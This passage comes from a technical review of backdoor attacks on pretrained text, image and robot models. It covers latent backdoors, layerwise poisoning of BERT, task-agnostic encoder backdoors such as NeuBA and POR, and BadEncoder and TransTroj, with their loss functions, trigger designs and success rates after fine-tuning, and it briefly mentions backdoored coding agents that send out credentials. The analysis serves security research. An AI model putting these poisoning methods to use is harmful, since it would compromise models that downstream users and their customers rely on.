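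The user doesn't know K_t either, so the safest choice is to tune every layer. But users usually start from a teacher because they have little data, and tuning more layers can then reduce accuracy. The student's clean accuracy fell as more layers were tuned on the same 6,000 photographs, because a large network can memorise a small dataset. Yao and colleagues suggest that the user run the attack on the downloaded model, find the earliest layer where it works and tune from there onward. An attacker with more resources could still make the attack work at an earlier layer than the user found.

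In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) retested the latent backdoor on newer image models, with the user training every layer. On satellite scenes with 45 classes, its ASR in a ResNet-50 was 2.3%, about what a model unaffected by the trigger would score if the classes were equally common. On tissue slides with two classes, the ordinary ASR was 57%, but the trigger changed the answer to the target in only 1.9% of the cases where it could have.

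This fits the earlier result but is weaker evidence of erasure than it looks. The satellite ASR was just as low before fine-tuning, as expected for a latent backdoor, and without a run in which the layers stayed frozen, we can't tell whether the backdoor was ever successfully planted in these models. A test by Jin and colleagues adds a little evidence. They planted the same type of trigger as the latent attack, but with their own method, which creates a dormant backdoor that the user's fine-tuning is supposed to activate. The trigger worked well right after poisoning and poorly after fine-tuning, although the attacker had deliberately suppressed it in between.

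### Poisoning every layer of BERT

Users of BERT usually train all its weights, so an attacker can't count on frozen layers. Li and colleagues, in their 2021 study of layerwise poisoning, rely instead on layers that barely change. They argue that fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers, which adapt to the task, and leaves the lower ones close to their published state. Ordinary poisoning measures the loss at the top of the network, so the upper layers can learn the trigger by themselves, which puts the backdoor in the layers that fine-tuning changes most.

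Their remedy is to measure the loss at every layer:

L = Σ_i [ L_P(F_c(Ĥ^i), Y^T) + L_FT(F_c(H^i), Y) ]

H^i is layer i's vector at the special marker that opens a clean text, and Ĥ^i is the same vector for a triggered text. F_c is one classification head that all layers share, Y is the correct label and Y^T is the attacker's target. (The paper prints H and Ĥ the other way round, which would teach the backdoor on clean texts and must be a slip.)

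The loss term for layer 1 falls only if the embeddings and layer 1 can recognise the trigger without the later layers. Layer 1 also receives gradients from all twelve terms, because every later layer builds on its output, whereas layer 12 receives gradients only from its own term. The attacker thus moves the backdoor into the earlier layers.

Latent backdoors and layerwise poisoning resist fine-tuning in different ways. With a latent backdoor, the later layers receive nearly the same representation for a triggered face as for the target's face, so they can't reject one without rejecting the other. Layerwise poisoning gives the later layers a signal for the target label, but that signal doesn't have to resemble anything in clean text. Fine-tuning could therefore teach those layers to ignore it, as it can with a rare word's embedding.

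### Triggers made of two words

The same study introduced the combinatorial triggers that evade a vocabulary scan. To make two rare tokens work only as a pair, the attacker adds a third term for each layer:

L_FT(F_c(H̃^i), Y)

where H̃^i comes from a text that contains just one of the two tokens. The model learns to give that text its correct label. On film reviews, one such model classified 87.5% of clean texts correctly and 87.9% of texts with a single token, so half a trigger did no visible harm.

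The pairs also affected survival. The table gives the ASR after three passes of clean fine-tuning, with one trigger per text. The user's learning rate was five times the attacker's in the film-review rows (SST-2 and IMDb) and two and a half times the attacker's in the spam rows (Lingspam and Enron).

| Attacker's data → user's data | Clean control | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise | Layerwise with word pair |
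|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| IMDb → IMDb | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| Lingspam → Lingspam | 0.7% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Enron → Lingspam | 0.7% | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| Enron → Enron | 0.4% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% | 72.4% |
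| Lingspam → Enron | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 32.2% |

On the short SST-2 reviews, where the older attacks had nearly stopped working, layerwise poisoning kept an attack success rate above 50%. It also lowered accuracy somewhat. The single-token version scored 89.5% and 90.5% on clean SST-2 reviews, compared with 92.5% for the control, and lost 3.5 to 5 points on IMDb.

The attack nearly fails in the fourth row. The ASR is only about six points above the control, and the poisoned model makes more mistakes on clean inputs. This is partly because the reviews are much longer, so a single trigger has less effect. With ten triggers per review, the ASR rose to 55.7% for layerwise poisoning, compared with 37.0% for plain poisoning and 17.5% for RIPPLe.

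The spam results fit the theory less well. When the attacker had the Lingspam data, layerwise poisoning did no better than the older methods. The gain there and in both Enron rows came from adding the word pair. Li and colleagues suppose that having to connect two tokens gives the model an association that clean training doesn't easily erase. They didn't test the pair without layerwise poisoning, so it might have done nearly as well by itself.

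The comparison also favors the new method. Li and colleagues left Embedding Surgery out of RIPPLe because, they said, it directly edits embeddings and so can't be compared fairly. But an attacker would naturally choose RIPPLES, the stronger attack in which Kurita and colleagues combined the two. The table shows that poisoning every layer beats poisoning through the top layer alone, but not that it beats the best earlier attack.

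### How still are the early layers?

To support their premise, Li and colleagues examined the fine-tuned models layer by layer. When they took a prediction from each layer, the backdoor was strong in the lower layers and weakened only in the top few. They also compared the marker's vector with and without the trigger. In the lower layers, the two vectors were almost the same in a model poisoned with RIPPLe but already differed after layerwise poisoning.

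These tests measure what the layers do, which is arguably more relevant than how far their weights moved. They also show that the backdoor is faintest in the top layer, which weakens the attack because the user's classifier takes its answer from that layer.

Later measurements on other networks mostly agree that the changes are uneven. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) fine-tuned a transformer that models orbits and measured each layer's relative change,

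δ = ‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖

where θ and θ′ are the layer's weights before and after. It was below 2% in the first five blocks and above 10% in the deeper ones. In language models, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that the dimensionality of the internal vectors hardly changed in the lower half of the network and rose sharply from about 60% of the way up. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found the main shifts in the later layers of OLMo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

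None of these three studies planted a backdoor. A 2% change in the direction that a backdoor depends on could damage the backdoor more than a 10% change elsewhere.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly in robot models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Over several clean fine-tuning runs, the weights that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the weights that read the robot's joint positions and output its actions. The team then planted a backdoor, triggered by an object such as a blue mug, in different parts of OpenVLA-7B. After clean fine-tuning on four groups of simulated tasks, the average ASR was 95.3% when the backdoor was in the stable parts, 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most.

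ASR here has an unusual definition: the share of the robot's normal success rate that is lost when the mug is in view. The attack therefore counts as successful even if the robot simply fails its task. In one group of tasks, the robot with the backdoor in its stable parts succeeded 95.6% of the time without the mug and 2.0% with it. On a real robot arm, the average ASR was 79.8%.

The ordering strongly supports the idea of planting a backdoor where the user's training changes least, though the sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues compare the three placements only after fine-tuning, so the 10.8% might partly reflect a backdoor that was weak to begin with. They also chose the stable parts by fine-tuning on the same groups of tasks they later used for the user's fine-tuning, which a real attacker couldn't do. But because the difference was a hundredfold or more, fine-tuning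 on other robot tasks would probably have led them to the same parts.

Their result also shows that depth alone doesn't determine which parts of the model are stable. The stable region includes the whole language model but excludes small components at both the input and the output. An attacker who simply chose the earliest layers would therefore have put some of the backdoor in a part that changes a great deal.

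### When the protection fails

Raising the learning rate is the best-documented way to weaken backdoors in layers that users can still train. All the methods that Li and colleagues compared survived fine-tuning on film reviews at the attacker's learning rate. Plain poisoning and RIPPLe began to fade at two and a half times that rate and fell below 50% at three and a half times. Layerwise poisoning lasted longer, but lost almost half its effect at five times the rate. Beyond that, the classifier no longer learned its task properly, so a user can't keep raising the rate until the backdoor is gone. The learning rate has no effect on frozen layers.

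Long training might do the same damage more slowly. Jin and colleagues derive a limit on how far plain gradient descent can carry the weights in T steps:

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ (γ/C) ((1 + ηC)^T − 1)

where γ is the length of the clean gradient at the start, η is the learning rate and C limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. With γ = 1, C = 10 and η = 0.001, the weights can move at most 0.17 in 100 steps. For 1,000 steps the limit is about 2,100, which guarantees nothing. Real training usually moves the weights much less than this, because the gradients shrink as the model learns the task. But nothing in the mathematics keeps the early layers still over a long run, and the users in Li and colleagues' experiments stopped after three passes.

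Fine-tuning on a distant domain could change even the earliest layers. When *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) trained a language model on a language it barely knew, the input embeddings and output layer changed most, followed by components in the middle and later layers. The study measured the total change in each matrix, which tends to be higher for large matrices such as embedding tables. Still, a model that has to learn new word pieces will almost certainly have to change its embeddings, and a backdoor at the bottom of the network would be directly exposed to those changes.

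A trigger can also fail when the new images differ too much from those used to plant the backdoor. Jin and colleagues planted their dormant backdoor using photographs of house numbers. After fine-tuning on house numbers, the trigger flipped 45% of eligible images to the target digit. In the same fine-tuned models, it flipped only 1.1% of handwritten digits, though the models still classified 89% of the clean ones correctly. When the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, the rate was 0.04%. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from changing the images, without further training. Yao and colleagues' iris attack worked across very different tasks, but the attacker had first retrained the teacher on irises.

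A latent backdoor also requires the user to add the target class. If the company never enrols the employee, its model cannot output the employee's name, however well the frozen layers preserve the trigger. The triggered photograph would still produce the employee's features, so the model would presumably output the name of whichever enrolled person looks most like the employee. If that person has access to the building, the attacker may still get in.

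## Backdoors for unknown tasks in language encoders

A latent backdoor needs photographs of one particular person, and RIPPLe needs data from a task like the user's. An attacker who publishes a general text encoder such as BERT may have neither, because different users will turn the same checkpoint into a spam filter, a film-review classifier or a news sorter. But most of them will add a new head that takes the encoder's output representation as input. To plant a task-agnostic backdoor, the attacker picks a vector v and trains the encoder to output it for any text that contains the trigger. Any head a user adds then receives nearly the same input for every triggered text, so it gives them all the same label.

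*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such attack, NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack). *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduced another, POR, named after its "predefined output representations".

### The two losses

Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, a study of how to defend against these attacks, give them a common form. The attacker looks for encoder weights θ that minimise

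λ_e E[ D(f_θ(x ⊕ t), v_t) ] + λ_u E[ L_u(f_θ, x) ]

where f_θ(x ⊕ t) is the output representation of text x with trigger t inserted, v_t is the vector chosen for that trigger, D measures the distance between the two, and L_u is low when the encoder still works normally on clean text. E is an average over texts, and the two λs set the balance.

The first loss moves the representations of triggered texts toward the chosen vector, much as the latent attack moved those of triggered photographs toward the target's features. Here the attacker can choose any vector and needs no labels, so ordinary text from Wikipedia or books is enough for training.

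The second loss is necessary because the encoder could otherwise satisfy the first by producing v_t for every text. NeuBA preserves normal behaviour on clean texts by continuing BERT's own pretraining on them, mainly the prediction of masked words. This training scores only the masked positions, so it protects the summary vector indirectly, through shared layers. POR instead keeps a frozen copy of the clean encoder and penalises any difference between the two models' vectors, at every position of a clean text and at every position except the attacked one in a triggered text. The attacker discards the copy before release. Both methods preserve accuracy well. A film-review classifier built on the NeuBA version of BERT scored 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for a clean control.

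Unlike the single-embedding attack, POR stores very little of the backdoor in the trigger's embedding. Shen and colleagues swapped the embeddings of a backdoored and a clean BERT. With clean embeddings and backdoored layers, triggered texts still produced almost exactly the malicious vector (a cosine similarity of 1.00 with the backdoored model's output). With backdoored embeddings and clean layers, the similarity was −0.02. Copying rows back from the official embedding table would therefore not repair this model.

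### Three other designs

*BadPre* corrupts the masked-word exercise. When a text contains a trigger, the attacker replaces the right answer for the hidden word with a random word, so the encoder learns to misread triggered text. The attack aims only to make the user's model fail and has no target vector. Replacing the answer with its opposite instead did not work. A film-review classifier built on that version still scored 92.3% on triggered reviews, probably because a word and its opposite fit the same contexts ("the film was good", "the film was bad").

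*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents BToP, an attack on users who add no head to the model. These users turn the task into masked-word prediction. For example, they put "It was a ___ movie" in front of a review and fine-tune the whole model to fill the gap with a word that stands for a label. BToP therefore ties the trigger to the vector at the masked position. It minimizes the distance between that vector and a fixed vector when the trigger is present, along with the ordinary masked-word prediction loss.

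In UOR, Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, let training find the vectors. They sort texts into groups, one for clean texts and one for each trigger, and minimise a contrastive loss

−E[ log( exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ) ]

where z_i is one text's vector, z_p belongs to another text in the same group, a runs over all the other texts, and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Take τ = 1, one group-mate with an inner product of 0.9 and one outsider with 0.1. The loss is 0.37. If training pushes the outsider away until its inner product is −0.5, the loss falls to 0.22. Each trigger's texts therefore bunch together, and the bunches spread out. A frozen clean encoder keeps the clean texts where they were, as in POR. UOR also searches for rare words that make good triggers, using gradients in much the same way as Wallace and colleagues did.

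### Which label the trigger gives

The attacker chooses the vector, but the user's training decides which label that vector gets. Take a head with two labels, which computes the score

d · v + b

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below. Here d is a vector of weights and b is a single number, the bias. The user's training sets both.

Shen and colleagues reason that if one trigger produces v, a second should produce −v, since that reverses the part of the score that depends on the vector. Suppose d · v = 3 and b = 0.5. The first trigger scores 3.5 and the second −2.5, so the attacker can obtain either label. If d · v = 0.3 with the same bias, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. Both triggers then give "positive", and the attacker can't use either to pass off a positive review as negative. In general, v and −v get opposite labels only if d · v is larger in absolute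 value than b.

That will often be the case, because d · v is the sum of 768 products and b is a single number. If each product is 0.1 in size with a random sign, the sum is typically about 2.8 in size, and it is smaller than a bias of 0.5 about one time in seven. The products in a real head are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

Even an attacker with the user's data couldn't predict which label a trigger would produce. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the head's starting weights among other things. The labels that the triggers produced changed from run to run.

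The attacker must therefore probe the finished model. Zhang and colleagues submit an input that contains only the trigger and note the model's answer. Du and colleagues found that this can mislead, because the trigger alone sometimes lands in a different region from the trigger inside a text. They instead insert the trigger into a set of real texts and take the most common answer.

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes an attacker using NeuBA or BadPre who tries the planted triggers until one makes the model predict the target label every time. With six triggers and 20 texts for each, this takes up to 120 queries. A spammer could run these queries by sending emails to their own account, but an attacker who can't see the model's predictions would have to guess which trigger works.

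### Several triggers, several labels

All these attacks plant several triggers, so that at least one is likely to produce the label the attacker wants. Shen and colleagues compared two sets of vectors. The first has nine vectors, starting with −1 in every position and changing another eighth of the entries to 1 at each step. The second divides the vector into three blocks and uses all eight combinations of 1 and −1 across the blocks. They repeated the poisoning and fine-tuning ten times and counted the share of labels that at least one trigger produced.

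If each of k triggers landed on one of c labels uniformly at random, the expected share of labels hit at least once would be 1 − (1 − 1/c)^k. The last column gives this figure for eight triggers as a baseline for the results.

| Dataset | Labels | Staircase, 9 triggers | Cube corners, 8 triggers | Random landing, 8 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% | 90% |
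| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% | 61% |

The corners covered about as many labels as triggers landing on labels at random would, and the staircase covered far fewer. Neighbouring vectors on the staircase agree in seven of eight blocks, so they probably often get the same label. Doubling the number of triggers raised coverage on YouTube to 82% for the corners and 58% for the staircase, compared with about 85% expected from random landing. That estimate assumes every label is equally likely, but real heads don't give each label an equal share of the space, so the corners may still be better than vectors picked at random.

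BToP's six vectors form three opposite pairs, with each pair perpendicular to the other two. UOR uses training to spread its vectors apart. Du and colleagues measure the result with a stricter version of coverage, which counts a label only if some trigger produces it at least 90% of the time.

### Results after full fine-tuning

The five attacks report success in different ways, so the last column of this table doesn't rank them.

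| Attack | What the trigger is tied to | Target vectors | Text tasks tested | Result after fine-tuning the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | Summary vector | Preset, far apart | Film reviews, toxic posts, spam | ASR of 92% to 100% for each label, best trigger |
| POR | Summary vector, or every position | Staircase or cube corners | 12 classification datasets, name recognition | Average ASR of 78% over six triggers |
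| BadPre | Random words in the masked-word exercise | None | Ten, including question answering and name recognition | Film-review accuracy of 51% with the trigger |
| BToP | Vector at the masked position | Preset, opposite or perpendicular | Six classification tasks with few examples | ASR of 98% to 100%, any of six triggers |
| UOR | Summary vector, or the trigger word's own vector | Learned | 11 classification datasets, multiple choice, name recognition | Better than preset vectors on text classification |

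Zhang and colleagues tested NeuBA by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, for five passes over clean data. They didn't test the same triggers on a clean control, but they did search a clean BERT for inputs that would fool the fine-tuned classifiers. On film reviews, those inputs had success rates of only 13.0% for "positive" and 6.3% for "negative", while NeuBA's triggers reached 100% and 93.0%, so the backdoor had clearly survived.

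The 93.0% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Four runs near 100% and one near 66% would give those figures. The harder label in each of the other two BERT tasks shows a similar spread. An attacker gets only one run, and it may be one where no trigger reliably produces the label they want.

Shen and colleagues got much lower ASRs for NeuBA. They tested the backdoored BERT that NeuBA's makers had uploaded to Hugging Face, with one trigger at the start of each text. One of the six triggers had an ASR of 98.7%, but the other five ranged from 6.5% to 29.8%, and the average was 31.0%. Two versions that they trained themselves averaged 30.6% and 36.1%, while POR averaged 78.3% with the same trigger symbols. Part of the gap exists because Zhang and colleagues report the best trigger for each label. This doesn't explain all of it, because an attacker with only one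 working trigger can reach only one label, and Zhang and colleagues reached both.

A trigger's position also affects how well it works. The trigger that had a 98.7% ASR at the start of a text needed an average of 4.4 copies to flip a label when inserted at random places.

Shen and colleagues use that count, the smallest number of copies that changes the label, as their main measure, and compare POR with RIPPLES, the strongest attack from Kurita and colleagues. Both attacks needed one copy on SST-2, the film-review task that the team used to plant the RIPPLES backdoor. On abusive Twitter posts, RIPPLES needed 6.3 copies and POR only 1.1. This is good evidence that an attacker who doesn't know the task should target a vector instead of a label. Spam remained difficult, as it had been for Kurita and colleagues, and POR needed five or six copies per email.

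BadPre reports its results as drops in performance. On film reviews, triggers cut accuracy from about 92% to 51%, and on a task with three labels, accuracy fell to 33%. On paraphrase detection, the F1 score fell to exactly zero, so the model didn't recognise a single true paraphrase. A classifier that gives nearly every input the same label would get these scores, so the trigger probably does produce a consistent label in many of these models, even though BadPre's training never aimed for one.

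BToP's high figures come from an easier test. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of the six triggers changes a correct answer, whatever the new answer is. By the same rule, sets of three randomly chosen phrases succeeded 4% to 33% of the time on clean models, so the planted triggers made a large difference. The users also trained on only 16 examples per label in most tasks, but the ASR was about the same with 128.

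### Prompt tuning

In BToP, the user fine-tunes every weight, so its results don't cover prompt tuning, in which the user trains only a few added vectors. The encoder stays frozen during prompt tuning, so training can't remove a backdoor from its weights. Wei and colleagues compared the two methods on training sets of increasing size and found that the backdoors gradually faded under full fine-tuning but persisted under prompt tuning.

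The vectors added in prompt tuning enter the encoder's calculations and could change its output. However, Wei and colleagues found that in one RoBERTa model with a POR backdoor, a triggered text's vector still had the same pattern of positive and negative entries as the attacker's vector after prompt tuning. The label this vector gets depends on the new head or prompt the user trains for each task. Du and colleagues tested UOR under full fine-tuning and two forms of prompt tuning, and found that learned vectors gave a higher average score across these methods than preset ones.

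### How far "task-agnostic" is true

In all five attacks, the attacker can plant the backdoor without data or labels from the user's task. However, the coverage results show that the attacker can't reach a chosen label in every task. Eight triggers can reach at most eight labels, and in practice they reached about six. Zhang and colleagues concede that NeuBA is hard to apply when a task has more classes than the attacker has triggers. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls NeuBA only "partially" task-agnostic because none of its preset vectors fell within the dog class in an image test.

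The attacker also has to guess which vector the user's task head will take as input. Some users average the vectors at all positions instead of using the one at the special [CLS] token. Shen and colleagues planted a trigger for each case in the same BERT model. On Amazon reviews, it took fewer than two copies of either trigger, on average, to flip a label.

Tasks that label every word are harder for an attacker to control. In name recognition, the model marks each word as part of a name, such as a person, place or organisation, or as not part of one. Shen and colleagues trained BERT to produce the target vector at every position of a triggered sentence. After fine-tuning, accuracy on words that belong to names fell from 98.5% to 0% with one trigger and 0.05% with the other, mostly because the model no longer marked them as names. An attacker could use this to hide names from a filter. But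 if every word has the same vector, every word gets the same label, so the attacker can't relabel one company as a person without changing the other labels in the sentence. UOR changes only the trigger word's own vector, which lets the attacker control that word's label. Both attacks have to be prepared for word-by-word labelling before the model is released, so the attacker needs some knowledge of the task.

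BadPre needs no such preparation, and its damage did carry over to other kinds of task. In name recognition, the score with triggers was 40.9, compared with 88.0 for a clean model. In question answering, where the model marks the start and end of the answer in a passage, the score fell from about 75 to 61 or 56, depending on which text, the question or the passage, contained the trigger. The attacker can make the model's answers worse but cannot choose what they will be.

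### When fine-tuning moves the vectors

Full fine-tuning can also move the vectors. Xu and colleagues searched a clean encoder for phrases that shifted its summary vector. After ordinary fine-tuning, which moved the summary vector a long way, these phrases worked hardly better than random words. Phrases that disturbed masked-word prediction did better, with an average ASR of up to 49.9% on models fine-tuned with a masked-word question, which suggests that this kind of fine-tuning changes the relevant vectors less.

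A backdoor can survive fine-tuning that moves the triggered texts away from v, as long as they move together and end up on one side of the head's boundary. It hardly matters which side, since the attacker learns the label by probing anyway.

Fine-tuning on enough data can disable the backdoor. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one POR model on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers began to weaken at 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Repeating the same data weakened the triggers much less. Over 25 passes, most weakened a little at first and then stayed level, which the team attributes to the model having nothing more to learn. They add that most classification datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples.

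The two 2021 studies disagree about how well common words survive fine-tuning as triggers. Zhang and colleagues found that triggers which occur in the user's data survive much worse, with an average ASR below 20% on spam, and that triggers whose embeddings are far from those of any word in the data survive best. In Shen and colleagues' test, "the" appeared 40,124 times in the user's data and still worked with an average of 1.7 extra copies, while "great" needed 8.4 and "bad" needed 14.8. Shen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disturbs the words that matter to the task and leaves the rest largely unchanged. Some of the disagreement may come from the studies' different measures, since a trigger that needs two or three copies counts as fairly effective in Shen and colleagues' study but as a failure in a test with a single copy.

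### Models that write text

These experiments mostly used encoders with a small new head. Zhang and colleagues tested only classification and left systems such as chatbots to later work. The label problem changes in a model that writes text, because the user normally keeps its output layer, which already maps vectors to words. The attacker can therefore check before release which word a vector produces. But a fixed vector at every position would repeat the same word, and most attackers want a whole sentence or command.

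More recent attacks on such models therefore train the output text itself. P-Trojan makes a model refuse to answer, and the backdoored coding agents issue a command that sends out a credentials file. Neither output depends on labels the user chooses later, so the attacker doesn't have to probe the finished model to learn which output the trigger produces. Fine-tuning can still weaken the link between the trigger and the output, as it did in the coding agents, so the attacker may have to check whether the trigger works.

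## Backdoored image encoders, frozen and fine-tuned

With an image encoder, an attacker can choose the label that a user's classifier will give to triggered pictures by tying the trigger to the vector for photographs of a real class. An arbitrary vector doesn't give the attacker that choice. If the encoder gives a triggered picture of a dog the same vector as a photograph of a truck, a classifier that recognises the truck will also label the dog a truck. How long the backdoor lasts depends on whether the user trains only a classifier on top of the encoder or trains the encoder as well.

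### BadEncoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, start from a clean image encoder f and train a copy of it, f′. The attacker needs at least one reference image of the target class, which can come from the web, and a large set of unlabelled images, which don't have to resemble the user's. The trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner. Training minimises

−s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(x_ref)) − λ₁ s(f′(x_ref), f(x_ref)) − λ₂ s(f′(x), f(x))

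averaged over the images, where s is cosine similarity, x is an unlabelled image, e is the trigger and x_ref is a reference image. Both λs are 1 by default.

The outer terms are the same two losses that the text attacks use. The middle term is new and keeps the reference image close to its original vector. Without it, training could bring the triggered images and the truck together by moving both to a region that a classifier would label "ship". When Jia and colleagues left this term out, the ASR fell from 99.7% to 59.2%.

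They pretrained an encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, then backdoored it and built classifiers on it for three other tasks. The attack success rate was 98.6% on German traffic signs, 99.1% on house numbers and 99.7% on STL10, another ten-class image set. It was at least 98.9% on an encoder released by Google and on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed within a percentage point of normal.

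The attack assumes that the user's task includes the target class and that the finished classifier recognises the reference image. With one photograph of a truck as the reference image, the ASR was 99.7%, but with two others it was 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier misclassified them. The main experiments use reference images that the classifier gets right, so their results understate how much the second assumption matters. An attacker without the user's data can't check whether the classifier will recognise an image, but can probably avoid the problem by using a few more pictures, since all three trucks together gave an ASR of 99.2%.

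### What a frozen encoder shows

The encoder's weights stay frozen in all these tests. The simulated user trains a small network on the encoder's output vectors for 500 passes over the data, except in some of the CLIP tests, where the user trains nothing. Those tests use zero-shot classification, in which CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of short descriptions such as "a photo of a truck".

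BadEncoder shows that a backdoor survives when the user trains a new classifier on a frozen encoder, which is the mildest form of adaptation. As with a latent backdoor in frozen layers, the user's training never overwrites the planted representation. Changing the classifier's size, learning rate or length of training left the attack success rate between 94% and 100%, as expected, since none of these changes affects the encoder.

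Many users keep the encoder frozen, so the threat is real, but those who want the best accuracy often fine-tune it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a clean CLIP encoder classified 61.9% of images correctly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, without further training. Training a classifier on the frozen encoder raised accuracy to 78.5%, and fine-tuning the encoder too raised it to 83.9%.

### Fine-tuning a BadEncoder model

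Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, fine-tuned the encoder itself as a step towards cleaning it. They trained a BadEncoder model on a small amount of clean data, apparently 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and then built the same three kinds of classifier on it. The clean control in this table comes from Jia and colleagues, who gave images stamped with the trigger to classifiers built on a clean encoder.

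| Task | ASR, clean control | ASR, encoder as released | ASR, encoder fine-tuned | Clean accuracy, as released | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2.8% | 98.6% | 5.2% | 82.3% | 78.3% |
| House numbers | 37.5% | 99.1% | 37.1% | 69.3% | 57.0% |
| STL10 | 10.4% | 99.7% | 22.5% | 76.2% | 68.9% |

A little fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. The 37.1% for house numbers is about what a model without the backdoor scores, because the target digit is the most common one in the data. Only STL10 shows a clear trace of the attack, at about 12 points above the control.

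The accuracy losses need the same care. On house numbers, accuracy fell by 12 points, but Jia and colleagues' honest encoder reached only 58.5%, so fine-tuning mostly removed a gain that the attacker's own training had accidentally produced. The seven-point loss on STL10 is real damage, and some of the drop in ASR there might come from a generally worse encoder. (The figures before fine-tuning match Jia and colleagues' to two decimal places, so Han and colleagues may have reused their results or their models.)

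In this test, the encoder was trained on more of its original pretraining data, then frozen while the classifiers learned their tasks. A user would normally train both together on labelled images from the new task instead, which is the case TransTroj addresses.

### TransTroj: choosing a trigger that already resembles the class

TransTroj, an attack that Wang and colleagues first posted in January 2024 and published in 2025, is motivated by a weakness of the white-square trigger. The user's images don't connect white squares with trucks, so clean training doesn't reinforce the connection. If the encoder already represented the trigger as something like a truck, training on the user's own pictures of trucks might help keep the backdoor working.

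They call this goal embedding indistinguishability (an embedding here is the encoder's output vector) and split it into two conditions. With t for the trigger and x_t for a genuine image of the target class, these are

s(f(x ⊕ t), f(x_t)) > ε₁ and s(f′(x ⊕ t), f′(x_t)) > ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are thresholds. The condition on the clean encoder f is pre-indistinguishability: triggered images must resemble the target class before the attacker has changed any weights. The condition on the backdoored encoder f′ is post-indistinguishability.

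To meet them, the attacker downloads ten pictures of the target class and averages the vectors that the clean encoder gives them. Call the average φ. The attacker then searches for the trigger that maximises the average of

s(f(x ⊕ t), φ)

over 50,000 unlabelled photographs. This trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image instead of a patch. It may change each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 110 to 130. Only after fixing the trigger does the attacker train the encoder, to maximise

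s(f′(x ⊕ t), φ) + λ s(f′(x), f(x))

with λ set to 10. (The paper prints this step as a minimisation, which would push the vectors apart and must be a slip.) The weights now have less to learn than in BadEncoder, because the trigger has already done part of the work. Jia and colleagues had considered optimising the trigger too, but left it out because a plain white square worked so well on frozen encoders.

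P-Trojan also searches for a trigger that fits clean training, but it compares gradients, whereas TransTroj compares output vectors and so doesn't directly estimate what a training step will do. Pre-indistinguishability describes the clean encoder, but the user ends up with different weights, and nothing guarantees that the resemblance carries over to them. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that fine-tuning can't alter this condition because it doesn't depend on the backdoor. The more plausible argument is that a user who trains on pictures of trucks will preserve the features the encoder uses to recognise trucks, including those that the trigger imitates.

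### Results after 20 passes of full fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues compared TransTroj with BadEncoder and with NeuBA, which ties its triggers to preset vectors. They attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and an image transformer, ViT-B/16. The simulated user then trained every weight for 20 passes over clean data from each of six tasks. Caltech 101 and Caltech 256 contain photographs of everyday objects, and the pets task has 37 breeds of cat and dog. The table gives the ASR after this training.

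| Encoder and attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadEncoder | 9.8% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-18, NeuBA | 13.7% | 4.6% | 7.7% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-18, TransTroj | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| VGG-11, BadEncoder | 9.6% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 59.0% | 33.6% | 75.1% |
| VGG-11, NeuBA | 57.2% | 49.4% | 53.3% | 63.9% | 48.7% | 60.5% |
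| VGG-11, TransTroj | 99.5% | 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| ViT-B/16, BadEncoder | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16, NeuBA | 82.0% | 78.2% | 67.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 65.0% |
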